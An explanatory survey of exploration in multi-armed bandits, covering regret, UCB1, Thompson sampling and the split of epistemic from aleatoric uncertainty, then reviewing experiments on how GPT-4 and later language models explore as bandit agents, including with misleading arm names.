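# Exploration guided by epistemic uncertainty in language-model agents, from bandits to active learning

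## Bandits, regret and the two kinds of uncertainty

Exploration means choosing an option at least partly to learn from the result. An agent that learns only from its own choices has to explore. A doctor who prescribes the same drug to every patient, for example, learns a lot about that drug and nothing about the alternatives. The multi-armed bandit problem is the usual mathematical model of this situation, and the standard algorithms for it track how much the agent still has to learn about each option. Large language models, the neural networks that generate text in chatbots, now face the same problem when they recommend products, moderate comments or propose experiments. But training on text doesn't by itself give them a record of what they still have to learn about each option. Researchers therefore have reason to test, case by case, whether a language model explores well and whether its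 uncertainty is the kind that exploration needs.

### The bandit problem

The bandit problem takes its name from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine, and imagines a machine with several levers, or arms. In each round, an agent pulls one arm and receives a random reward. In the stochastic version, each arm has a fixed reward distribution that the agent does not know. The agent sees only the reward of the arm it pulled. The monograph *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) attributes the problem's difficulty to this partial feedback. If the agent saw every arm's reward in every round, it could simply choose the arm with the highest average reward so far.

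The usual score is regret, the expected reward that the agent loses by not choosing the best arm. Write $\mu_a$ for the mean reward of arm $a$, $\mu^*$ for the highest of these means and $a_t$ for the arm pulled in round $t$. The cumulative regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\mu^* - \mu_{a_t}\right).$$

Dividing cumulative regret by $T$ gives the average regret per round. Since the definition uses mean rewards, pulling the best arm adds no regret, even when the reward happens to be low. If an agent keeps making the same mistake, its cumulative regret grows in proportion to $T$. With a good algorithm, cumulative regret grows more slowly than $T$, so average regret shrinks towards zero.

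In a contextual bandit, the agent sees some information (the context) before each choice, and the rewards depend on it. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) places this version between fixed rewards and arbitrarily changing ones, because the observed contexts fully explain how the reward distributions change. *On the Importance of Uncertainty in Decision-Making with Large Language Models* (Felicioni, Maystre and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a system that reads each user comment and decides whether to publish it. Publishing a toxic comment brings a large negative reward, while holding back any comment brings a neutral one, so the system never learns how readers would have reacted to the comments it held back. Regret in this setting compares the agent with the best rule for choosing actions based on context.

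Most of what follows uses an example with two arms, each of which gives a reward of 1 or 0 when pulled. Arm A has given a 1 on 50 of its 100 pulls, and arm B on one of its two pulls, so both average 0.5. Which arm should the agent pull next?

### Why a greedy agent gets stuck

A greedy agent always pulls the arm with the best current estimate. Here it faces a tie. Suppose that B pays out 80% of the time and A 50%, and that the agent breaks the tie by choosing B. The next pull of B has a 0.2 probability of paying nothing, in which case B's average drops to 1/3 and the agent goes back to A. Because A's average is based on 100 pulls, it will hardly change and is very unlikely ever to fall below 1/3. The agent will therefore very likely keep pulling A, losing an expected 0.3 per round compared with always pulling B.

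A greedy agent corrects its estimate of an arm that looks better than it is, because it keeps pulling that arm, but it can stop pulling an arm that looks worse than it is and so never get the data to correct the estimate. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* gives an example that can be solved by hand. One arm always gives a reward of 1/2, and the other gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. The agent tries each arm once and is greedy from then on. With probability 1/4, the better arm gives 0 on its single trial and the agent never pulls it again. Each later round then adds 1/4 to the regret, so expected regret grows by at least 1/16 per round.

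The crudest remedy is epsilon-greedy, in which the agent pulls a random arm with some small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise acts greedily, so it never abandons an arm for good. But Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) point out in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* that a constant $\varepsilon$ still gives linear regret, because the agent keeps pulling arms at random long after it has found the best one. Regret grows only logarithmically if $\varepsilon$ shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, though their proof needs a lower bound on the gap between the best arm and the runner-up, which an agent would not normally know.

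Random exploration also ignores which arms are worth exploring. In *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) imagine three arms: one has succeeded in 600 of 1,000 pulls, another in 400 of 1,000, and the third in 2 of 5. The second arm is almost certainly not the best, but the third might be, because it has been tried only five times. Epsilon-greedy is equally likely to explore either.

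### UCB1

Upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms pull the arm whose reward could plausibly be highest. The standard form, UCB1, comes from Auer and colleagues and runs as follows:

1. Pull every arm once.
2. In each later round, compute for each arm the score $\hat\mu + \sqrt{2\ln t / n}$, where $\hat\mu$ is the arm's average reward, $n$ the number of times the agent has pulled it, and $t$ the total number of pulls so far.
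3. Pull the arm with the highest score, record the reward and repeat.

The square root is the exploration bonus, an amount added to an arm's estimate because little is known about it. Its size comes from a standard inequality for averages of bounded random variables, which ensures that, for a given number of pulls, the chance that an arm's true mean lies above its score is at most $t^{-4}$. The bonus shrinks as $n$ grows and rises slowly with $\ln t$ while the arm is not pulled, so the agent eventually pulls every arm again.

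In the example, $t = 102$ and $\ln t \approx 4.62$. Arm A scores $0.50 + \sqrt{9.25/100} \approx 0.80$ and arm B scores $0.50 + \sqrt{9.25/2} \approx 2.65$, so UCB1 pulls B. A score of 2.65 is not a believable estimate of B's reward, which is at most 1. The bonus is very large when $n$ is tiny, and it stays large enough that if B failed on every further pull, UCB1 would pull it 15 times in a row before returning to A.

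The reason this works at all is what *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* calls optimism in the face of uncertainty. As long as the true means lie inside their confidence intervals, the loss in any round cannot exceed the width of the chosen arm's interval. A costly pull therefore happens only where the interval is wide, and the pull itself narrows it. Auer and colleagues turn this into a guarantee for any rewards between 0 and 1. With $\Delta_i = \mu^* - \mu_i$ for the shortfall of arm $i$, expected cumulative regret after any number $T$ of rounds is at most

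$$8\sum_{i:\,\Delta_i>0}\frac{\ln T}{\Delta_i} + \left(1+\frac{\pi^2}{3}\right)\sum_i \Delta_i .$$

If the two arms have mean rewards of 0.5 and 0.8, this bound is about 186 after 1,000 rounds, compared with a regret of 300 for an agent stuck on A. The bound is larger when the arms are close because the agent needs more pulls to tell them apart. A bonus of the same shape also gives a guarantee that does not depend on the gaps. For $K$ arms, regret is at most of order $\sqrt{KT}$ up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can improve on this by more than those factors in the worst case.

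UCB1 is simple and safe, but it isn't especially strong. In simulations by Auer and colleagues, a variant that also estimates each arm's variance did substantially better than UCB1 in essentially every test, though they could not prove a regret bound for it. A carefully tuned epsilon-greedy with shrinking $\varepsilon$ almost always did best, but it got worse quickly when the tuning was off. So beating plain UCB1 over a few hundred rounds is weaker evidence of a strong agent than it may sound.

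### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling dates from 1933 and replaces the bonus with a random draw. It needs a posterior, the probability distribution over an unknown quantity after taking the data into account. For an arm that pays 0 or 1 the unknown quantity is the success rate $\theta$, and the convenient distribution for it is the Beta distribution. Beta(1, 1) is uniform between 0 and 1, which makes it a natural prior (the distribution before any data). Each success adds one to the first number and each failure adds one to the second. Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling*, set out the algorithm in this form:

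1. Start every arm at Beta(1, 1).
2. In each round, draw one value of $\theta$ for each arm from that arm's current distribution.
3. Pull the arm with the highest draw, observe the reward and update that arm's distribution.

The probability that the algorithm pulls an arm then equals the posterior probability that this arm is the best. In the three-armed case from Russo and colleagues, the algorithm chooses the arm with 600 successes in 1,000 pulls with probability about 0.82, the arm with 2 successes in 5 pulls with probability about 0.18, and the arm with 400 successes in 1,000 pulls almost never. It still explores the second arm because five pulls leave that arm's success rate uncertain.

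Arm A in the running example has the posterior Beta(51, 51) and arm B has Beta(2, 2). Both are symmetric around 0.5, so Thompson sampling pulls each arm exactly half the time, whereas UCB1 was certain to choose B given the same data. B's sampled success rates vary more than A's, with about 35% of B's draws above 0.6 compared with about 2% of A's. One more success on B would raise its share of pulls to about 68%, and one more failure would lower it to about 32%. Five failures in a row would lower it to about 4%, while UCB1 would still need ten more failures after those five before it switched to A.

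Thompson sampling draws a plausible success *rate* for each arm, and Russo and colleagues warn against the common mistake of reading this as drawing a plausible *outcome*. Suppose an agent instead simulated one 0-or-1 outcome for each arm and pulled the arm with the better result, breaking ties at random. Given one arm with 600 successes in 1,000 pulls and another with 400 in 1,000, it would pull the worse arm about 40% of the time, and more data would not fix this. The distinction matters for language models because they produce simulated outcomes most readily.

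Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that, for any algorithm that does reasonably well on every problem, regret must grow at least logarithmically, with a constant that depends on how easily data can distinguish each arm from the best one. Kaufmann, Korda and Munos (2012), in *Thompson Sampling*, gave the first proof that Thompson sampling reaches this limit for 0-or-1 rewards. Agrawal and Goyal gave a different proof and added a bound of order $\sqrt{KT\ln T}$ that holds whatever the gaps between the arms' mean rewards. For arms with success rates of 0.5 and 0.8, the limiting rate is about $1.3\ln T$, while the leading term in the UCB1 guarantee is about $27\ln T$. These are guarantees, and actual performance differs by less than their ratio suggests. The guarantees for Thompson sampling hold for arms with fixed, unknown success rates, so they don't require the uniform prior to be true. They do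 require the agent to compute the posterior and draw from it, which is easy for a Beta distribution but hard for a neural network.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Both algorithms treat B differently from A although the two arms have the same average. To the agent, the next reward from either arm is a coin flip, but the uncertainty has different sources. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the outcome, and more data does not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so further observations reduce it. A's uncertainty is nearly all aleatoric, since the agent knows that this arm behaves like a fair coin. B's uncertainty is partly epistemic, because B might be a fair coin or might give a reward 80% of the time.

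Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, give two ways to make the split exact. Let $y$ be the next outcome and $\theta$ the unknown parameters, with a posterior given the data so far. The law of total variance says

$$\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}[y]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\operatorname{Var}[y\mid\theta]\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_\theta\big[\mathbb{E}[y\mid\theta]\big]}_{\text{epistemic}} .$$

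The first term on the right measures how much the outcome would vary if $\theta$ were known, averaged over the plausible values of $\theta$. The second measures how much the predicted mean varies across those values. For a 0-or-1 outcome, the aleatoric part is the average of $\theta(1-\theta)$, and the epistemic part is the variance of $\theta$. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) uses this form for classification.

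The other split uses entropy, a measure of unpredictability in bits, with one bit for a fair coin:

$$\underbrace{H[y]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H[y\mid\theta]\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y;\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}} .$$

The last term is the mutual information between the outcome and the parameters, that is, how much learning one would tell the agent about the other. The two arms come out like this:

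| | Arm A (50 of 100) | Arm B (1 of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior for the success rate | Beta(51, 51) | Beta(2, 2) |
| Total variance of next reward | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Aleatoric variance | 0.2476 | 0.20 |
| Epistemic variance | 0.0024 | 0.05 |
| Total entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Expected entropy (aleatoric) | 0.993 bits | 0.842 bits |
| Mutual information (epistemic) | 0.007 bits | 0.158 bits |

By either measure, B has more than twenty times as much epistemic uncertainty as A, a difference that total uncertainty does not reveal. The choice of split hardly matters in this example, but it can matter for numerical outcomes with oddly shaped distributions. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) notes that variance captures only the second moment of a distribution. Entropy also reflects disagreement about the rest of its shape.

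If a language model assigns each arm in the table a 50% chance of success, those probabilities give only the total uncertainty, even if they are perfectly calibrated. Splitting the total into epistemic and aleatoric parts requires the posterior over $\theta$, and a language model has no explicit $\theta$ to inspect. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (Jayasekera, Si and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a bound that doesn't require sampling from the posterior, and other researchers use other substitutes. How well the agent explores depends a lot on how good the substitute is.

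### Learning for its own sake

Mutual information is also the expected information gain, which is how much the agent should expect the entropy of its beliefs about $\theta$ to fall once it sees $y$. In active learning, gaining information is the whole aim, so the learner chooses data that should give the best possible model from as few observations as possible. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, start from the expected fall in posterior entropy and rearrange it into total entropy minus expected entropy, which is far easier to compute because it involves only the predicted outcomes. The best query under this rule is one where the overall prediction is uncertain but each plausible setting of the parameters gives a confident prediction, so that these predictions disagree.

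Querying wherever the prediction is most uncertain works if the noise is the same everywhere. Otherwise, as Houlsby and colleagues explain, the learner keeps returning to noisy points from which it can learn nothing more. Depeweg and colleagues compared choosing by epistemic uncertainty with choosing by total uncertainty on three simulated problems, in each of which a neural network collected batches of data for 150 iterations. When the noise varied across the input range, choosing by epistemic uncertainty gave a test log-likelihood (higher is better) of −1.79, against −1.92 for total uncertainty. On a more complicated simulated system, the figures were 1.18 and 0.57. On the remaining problem, where total and epistemic uncertainty rose in the same places, the two rules did about equally well. These are toy problems with five repetitions each, but all three results match the theory.

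Active learning and bandit algorithms use epistemic uncertainty for different purposes. If we add an arm C to the example, with 2 successes in 20 pulls, one more pull of C has an expected information gain of about 0.031 bits. That is over four times the gain from A, so an active learner choosing between the two would pull C. The information is of little use to an agent that maximizes reward, because C is almost certainly worse than A. Thompson sampling would choose C over A less than once in a thousand rounds, and even UCB1, with its large exploration bonus, scores C at 0.79 and A at 0.81. Regret is therefore the wrong measure for an active learner, which can do its job well while repeatedly pulling bad arms. Some methods, such as information-directed sampling, explicitly weigh information against reward.

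### Where a language model can come in

A language model can take over different parts of a bandit algorithm. In the most direct arrangement, a prompted agent reads a description of the task and the history of pulls and rewards, then names the next action itself. The model's weights stay fixed, so any learning is in-context learning from that history. Nothing in this setup computes a posterior or a bonus, so any role of epistemic uncertainty has to be inferred from the agent's behaviour, for instance from whether it treats A and B differently.

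A language model can also predict rewards and leave the choice of arm to a conventional algorithm. A single predicted reward per arm supports only greedy or epsilon-greedy choice. UCB and Thompson sampling also need a measure of epistemic uncertainty about each arm's mean reward. The spread of repeated samples of the next outcome is not that measure, because it mixes epistemic uncertainty with aleatoric noise.

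The language model can also play a less direct role. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) lists representations of the context and prior knowledge, along with reward prediction, among the things that language models can contribute to a bandit algorithm. Felicioni and colleagues use the model for representations. They replace its final layer, which predicts the next word, with a linear layer that turns the model's internal features into an expected reward for each action. Epistemic uncertainty is then uncertainty about the network's weights, but an exact posterior over so many weights is intractable, so they approximate it.

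Prior knowledge changes the starting distribution. If a model's background knowledge suggested that B should pay out about 80% of the time, with as much confidence as ten pulls would give, B would start at Beta(8, 2) instead of Beta(1, 1) and reach Beta(9, 3) after its two real pulls. Its epistemic variance would fall from 0.05 to about 0.014 with no further observations. This helps if the model is right. If the model put the figure at 20% with the same confidence and B really paid out 80% of the time, Thompson sampling would pull B in about 4% of rounds instead of half, and would need correspondingly more rounds to correct the mistake.

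## GPT-4 as a prompted agent on a five-button bandit

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested how well GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 explore as prompted agents, with no posterior or exploration bonus to guide them. These models are now old, but researchers still use the paper's task and measures of failure, including in experiments that give the agent explicit uncertainty estimates.

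### The task and the prompts

The prompt puts the model in a room with blue, green, red, yellow and purple buttons. One button gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and the other four with probability 0.4, so each wrong press lowers the expected reward by 0.2. The prompt includes the number of rounds and a note that the buttons may differ, but not the probabilities. An easier version has four buttons, where the best gives a reward with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25.

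Krishnamurthy and colleagues varied five features of the prompt, with two options for each, which makes 32 designs:

- **Scenario:** the model presses buttons, or it picks advertisements to show to website visitors.
- **Framing:** the prompt is neutral, or it hints at the need to explore. In the buttons scenario the hint consists of telling the model that it is a bandit algorithm.
- **History:** the model sees a raw list of every press and its result, or a summary with the number of presses and the average reward for each button.
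- **Answer:** the model names one button, or it gives a probability for each button and a program draws from that distribution.
- **Reasoning:** the model answers at once, or it first writes out its reasoning step by step (chain of thought).

The experiments also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. GPT-4 often skipped the reasoning when only the opening instructions asked for it, so some of its prompts repeated the request at the end.

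The main runs lasted 100 rounds. GPT-3.5 played 20 runs under each of 48 combinations of prompt and temperature, and Llama 2 played 10 runs under each of 32. GPT-4 was much slower and more expensive, so it played 10 runs under each of 10 representative combinations.

For comparison, Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran three standard algorithms 1,000 times each: a greedy agent, Thompson sampling with a uniform prior, and UCB. Their UCB gave a button pressed $n$ times an exploration bonus of $\sqrt{1/n}$. After 100 rounds, that is about a third of the UCB1 bonus, so their version wastes fewer presses than UCB1 and is harder to beat.

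### Measuring failure without relying on reward

Reward is a poor measure of exploration in an experiment this small. In 100 rounds, the median UCB run earned about 51 and the median greedy run about 48. Luck alone shifts a single run's total by about 5 in either direction, and would still shift an average over ten runs by about 1.5. More or longer runs would help, but every round requires a separate call to the model, so Krishnamurthy and colleagues instead looked for patterns of choice that predict poor reward in the long run.

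A suffix failure at round $t$ is a run in which the agent never chooses the best arm from round $t$ to the last round $T$. The suffix failure frequency is the fraction of runs that fail this way, and the main results use $t = T/2$. More rounds are unlikely to help in such a run, because the agent is stuck on worse arms, as a greedy agent can be.

An agent can avoid that trap by pressing everything equally often for ever, which is also a failure. To detect it, let $n_a$ be the number of times the agent chose arm $a$ in a run of $T$ rounds with $K$ arms, and compute

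$$K \cdot \text{MinFrac} = K \cdot \min_a \frac{n_a}{T},$$

averaged over runs. The value is 1 if the agent chose all arms equally often and 0 if it never tried one of them. UCB scored 0.18 after 100 rounds, which means that its least-used button got about four presses. A value that stays well above those of UCB and Thompson sampling as the rounds go by indicates what Krishnamurthy and colleagues call a uniform-like failure.

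### How GPT-4 played

The basic prompt uses the neutral buttons scenario, shows the raw history, and asks for a single button with no reasoning. The table gives results for 100 rounds on the harder task at temperature 0. "Greedy choices" are rounds in which the agent pressed a button with the highest average reward so far.

| Agent | Suffix failures | K × MinFrac | Greedy choices | Median total reward |
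|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.28 | 62% | 49 |
| UCB | 2% | 0.18 | 76% | 51 |
| Greedy | 48% | 0.05 | 100% | 48 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% | 0.03 | 52% | 53 |
| Basic + hint | 70% | 0.05 | 59% | 49 |
| Basic + summary | 60% | 0.07 | 99% | 52 |
| Basic + chain of thought | 50% | 0.09 | 78% | 47 |
| Basic + distribution as answer | 0% | 0.41 | 45% | 47 |
| Hint + summary + chain of thought | 30% | 0.09 | 93% | 54 |
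| The same, with the request to reason repeated | 0% | 0.33 | 69% | 49 |

GPT-4 with the basic prompt earned more reward than UCB, but in half of its runs it never pressed the best button in the last 50 rounds. In some runs it found the best button almost immediately and kept pressing it, and in the others it hardly ever pressed it. Over 100 rounds, the reward from the lucky runs hides the reward lost in the unlucky ones.

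With only five failures in ten runs, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 80%, so the longer test is important. Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran the basic prompt 20 times for 500 rounds each. In more than 60% of these runs, GPT-4 chose the best button only a handful of times. By the end, its reward was also far below that of UCB and Thompson sampling.

None of the single changes to the prompt solved the problem. The summary gave GPT-4 the press counts and averages, which is all the data UCB or Thompson sampling uses, but GPT-4 pressed the button with the best average 99% of the time. Asking for a distribution removed the suffix failures but produced uniform-like failures. When GPT-4 answered with distributions in runs of 200 rounds, it kept spreading its presses over all the buttons and earned much less than the algorithms.

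### The prompt that worked

GPT-4 passed both tests with one combination of settings: temperature 0, the hint, the summarised history and the repeated request to reason. With these settings, it had no suffix failures in ten runs and switched between buttons about as often as Thompson sampling does. Without the repeated request, three runs in ten failed and GPT-4 chose greedily 93% of the time.

To check the result, Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran this prompt 40 times for 200 rounds, along with a version with the raw history instead of the summary. Suffix failures occurred in 3% of runs with the summary and 12% with the raw history. They concluded that GPT-4 can explore, but only if the history is summarized for it. That would be a serious limitation, since a summary of each arm is of little use when there are many arms or contexts and the agent has seen each only a few times.

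The evidence for the summary is weaker than this conclusion suggests. Those percentages correspond to one run and five runs out of 40. If the two prompts were equally good, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in five. The median reward was higher with the raw history, at about 53 per 100 rounds, than with the summary, at 51. The greedy agent earned 52 and UCB 54. So the successful prompt succeeded in the sense that it showed no sign of a lasting failure. Krishnamurthy and colleagues expected it to find the best button eventually, but 200 rounds were too few to show that in the rewards.

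The recipe also didn't work for the other models. With the hint, the summary and chain of thought at temperature 0, GPT-3.5 had suffix failures in 85% of its runs and Llama 2 in all ten.

A concurrent study by Park and colleagues, cited by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, provides some independent support for the idea that the form of the history matters. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did well on the same five-armed problem when the history listed losses reweighted by how likely the agent had been to choose each arm. Both models failed in one way or the other without the reweighting.

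### What the experiment could say about causes

The simplest explanation would be that GPT-4 is greedy. This fits the easier task, where most prompts led to nearly greedy play and no suffix failures. A greedy agent has suffix failures in only 19% of runs on that task, so it would get through three runs, the number GPT-4 played per prompt, without a failure about half the time. GPT-4's good results there are therefore little evidence of exploration.

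The explanation does not hold on the harder task. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 chose greedily in only 52% of rounds, less often than UCB. It often pressed buttons other than the current leader, but this did not reliably lead it back to the best one. In some runs it left at least one button untried.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues then tested single decisions by generating 30-round histories and showing them to GPT-3.5 and to the algorithms. They recorded how often each picked the arm with the best average and how often it picked a least-tried arm. The results depended heavily on who or what had made the earlier choices. UCB picked a least-tried arm 46% of the time when those choices had been random, and 9% of the time when UCB had made them. Two of the four GPT-3.5 prompts looked normal by this test although they failed in full runs. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore left open whether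 the models explore too little or too indiscriminately.

The experiments also couldn't show whether epistemic uncertainty played any part in the success, because the summary always contained both the averages and the press counts. A summary without the counts would have been a useful comparison, since if GPT-4 had played just as well, its exploration could not have depended on how much it knew about each button. The paper ends by suggesting that harder problems may require fine-tuning or training data with examples of exploration.

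### Later tests on plain bandits

Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration with Foundation Models*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Gemini 1.5 on bandits with three and five arms, drawing each arm's success rate at random between 0 and 1. They compared a prompt to maximise reward "by pulling the arm" with the highest chance of success with a prompt to maximise it "by finding out which arm" had the highest chance. With the first wording, the models often settled early on a bad arm. GPT-4 with the second wording had the lowest regret of the language models. On two-armed problems, it performed about as well as UCB and Thompson sampling when the success rates differed by 0.4 or more, but it struggled when they differed by 0.2, as they do in the buttons task.

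Newer models also commit early, at least when they answer without reasoning. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek choose between two arms by replying with a single token (the unit of text a model produces at each step). Each model played 200 runs of 100 rounds per condition. When both arms gave a reward 25% of the time and the temperature was 0, the models chose the same arm in at least 80 of the 100 rounds in 90% to 97% of runs. This didn't lower their expected reward, since the arms were equally good, but it shows that they rarely went back to check the other arm.

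When one arm gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, the models chose the better arm in 95% to 98% of rounds. This is weak evidence of good exploration, because the better arm was always the one called X, and the models nearly always started with X anyway. Raising the temperature to its maximum didn't improve their exploration. Gemini 2.5 switched arms much more often, including after wins, and its reward fell from 74 to 50.

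A small model did far worse on the original task. *DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) ran Llama-3.1 8B 20 times for 500 rounds each. At temperature 0, the model had suffix failures in 90% of runs and a cumulative regret of 90, compared with 100 for never pressing the best button. The greedy agent's regret was 49 and UCB's was 18. At temperature 1.5, the suffix failures disappeared and the model's regret fell to 35. The added randomness helps, but as in epsilon-greedy, it does not depend on how often the agent has tried each arm. *Semantic Bandits* (2026), which studies the effect of giving the arms meaningful names, dropped Llama-3.1 8B after pilot runs because the model explored too little.

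One result in the other direction is hard to believe. *TextBandit* (Lim, Damerla and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose the best arm 89.2% of the time, against 51.1% for Thompson sampling. The paper describes 500 runs of 25 rounds in which the better of two arms gives a reward 65% of the time. Always pulling that arm would earn about 8,125 rewards in total, yet the paper reports 11,150 for Qwen3-4B.

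### Reasoning models and people

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, do explore differently. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) covers three reasoning models (o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1) and three conventional ones (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3). The paper fits statistical models of choice that separate directed exploration, where an agent prefers an option because it knows less about it, from random exploration, where its choices are noisier. Directed exploration more closely matches an exploration bonus.

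With two arms and fixed rewards, the models that reasoned showed about as much random and directed exploration as people did. With four arms whose rewards drifted over time, they showed less directed exploration than people, even in some cases where their regret was similar. Similar regret therefore doesn't imply that a model handles uncertainty the way people do.

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, separated collecting evidence from using it. In their game, one of four buttons lights up red 90% of the time and the others do so 50% of the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, then names the 90% button. Some buttons are blocked in each round. Only the final answer counts, so the game is closer to active learning than to a bandit. An optimal player wins 67.8% of games. People won about 61%, and the best language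 model, GPT-5 mini, did about as well.

Guiomar and colleagues then worked out how often each player would have won by drawing the best possible conclusion from the evidence it had collected. This let them divide the shortfall into a part due to poor sampling and a part due to poor inference. Across eight models, more reasoning cut the loss from poor inference by 10.9 percentage points and the loss from poor sampling by only 3.0. Several models matched people at drawing conclusions, but all of them were worse at choosing which button to press. GPT-5 at low reasoning effort pressed buttons almost without regard to the evidence so far. High effort improved its choices a lot, though not to the human level.

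The closest test of 2026's frontier models, *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026), uses a harder problem than a plain bandit. Models had 60 noisy measurements to find a good candidate among 160,000 simulated proteins, with reasoning off or at a minimum. Each measurement could test a new candidate or repeat an old one, and only the final pick counted. On an artificial version of the problem, Claude Opus 4.7 used 75% of its measurements on repeats, GPT-6.1 Sol 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 14%. All three picked a worse candidate than a simple scripted rule that used 24% on repeats, although Karim and Keon had tuned that rule after the fact.

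Karim and Keon also tried the equivalent of the summarised history on Opus 4.7 and two older models that repeated too much, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1. A running table gave the models an explicit measure of uncertainty by listing the number of readings, the average and the standard error for each candidate. The table changed the share of repeats by at most five percentage points. Even when Karim and Keon removed the noise, so that a second reading added no information, these models spent between half and nearly all of their measurements on repeats. Listing the untried candidates did reduce the share. Much of the repetition therefore seems to come from trouble thinking of new candidates that might work, a problem an agent doesn't have with five buttons.

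## Bandits whose options have meaningful names

The names of most real options carry some information about their rewards, whereas the colour of a button carries none. A language model, unlike UCB1, reads these names. *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (2024) found that models learn from rewards more easily when labels have a meaning, though they still learn when every label is just a number. The labels in that work were correct. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung tested how exploration changes when the names may be wrong.

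### Three arms, four kinds of name

The three arms have average rewards of 75, 50 and 25, and a run lasts 10 turns. In the main results the rewards have no noise, so a single pull reveals an arm's average reward. Adding noise did not change the overall pattern.

Austin and colleagues gave the arms four kinds of name. Neutral names are random strings such as "f4tjo5". Sentiment names are adjectives such as "excellent", "typical" and "awful". Ranked names are "Highest Reward", "Intermediate Reward" and "Lowest Reward". World-knowledge names let the model guess each arm's value, as with fields called "Productive Grassland", "Rocky Hills" and "Arid Desert". In the helpful condition the names match the rewards, and in the misleading condition the best and worst arms swap names.

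Depending on the scenario, the prompt describes a three-armed bandit outright, puts the model in the position of a farmer choosing a field, or asks it to recommend clothes to a user in a stated climate. In the clothing task, "tank top" sounds like the best shirt for warm weather and the worst for cold.

OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite each completed 10 runs per condition, with a prompt adapted from the summarised-history prompt that had worked for GPT-4. OLMo and Qwen were limited to 150 tokens of reasoning per turn and Gemini had no limit, which may explain some of the difference between models.

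The score is cumulative regret divided by 500 points, the regret from choosing the worst arm on every turn. Trying each arm once and then staying with the best gives a regret of 75 points, or a score of 0.15. UCB1 also scored 0.15. An agent that picks one arm at random and keeps choosing it would score 0.5 on average. In the table, the first figure is for helpful names and the second is for misleading ones.

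| Model | Names | Bandit | Farm | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Neutral | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| | Sentiment | 0.09 / 0.29 | 0.14 / 0.29 | 0.10 / 0.34 |
| | Ranked | 0.00 / 0.79 | 0.03 / 0.71 | 0.01 / 0.90 |
| | World knowledge | – | 0.10 / 0.28 | 0.04 / 0.86 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | Neutral | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| | Sentiment | 0.28 / 0.51 | 0.43 / 0.55 | 0.10 / 0.90 |
| | Ranked | 0.04 / 0.79 | 0.03 / 0.91 | 0.00 / 1.00 |
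| | World knowledge | – | 0.01 / 0.97 | 0.07 / 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Neutral | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| | Sentiment | 0.15 / 0.15 | 0.15 / 0.15 | 0.15 / 0.15 |
| | Ranked | 0.13 / 0.27 | 0.15 / 0.17 | 0.15 / 0.22 |
| | World knowledge | – | 0.15 / 0.15 | 0.07 / 0.56 |
| UCB1 | Any | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

With neutral names, Qwen and Gemini did about as well as UCB1. Helpful ranked names let Qwen go straight to the best arm in the bandit scenario and stay there, for a regret of 0.00. Swapping two of the names raised its regret to 0.79. The names had little effect on Gemini, except in the clothing task, where misleading world-knowledge names raised its regret from 0.07 to 0.56. OLMo hardly explored in the farm and clothing tasks, even with neutral names. Its regret of 1.00 means it recommended the worst item on all ten turns of all ten runs.

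With only ten runs, a gap like 0.15 against 0.17 could be luck, but the big differences can't be. The ranked names are a slightly unfair test, because a prompt that calls the worst arm "Highest Reward" contains a false statement, and an agent that accepts it as true has no reason to explore. The clothing names are a more interesting test because the model relies on its own knowledge of what people wear in the cold.

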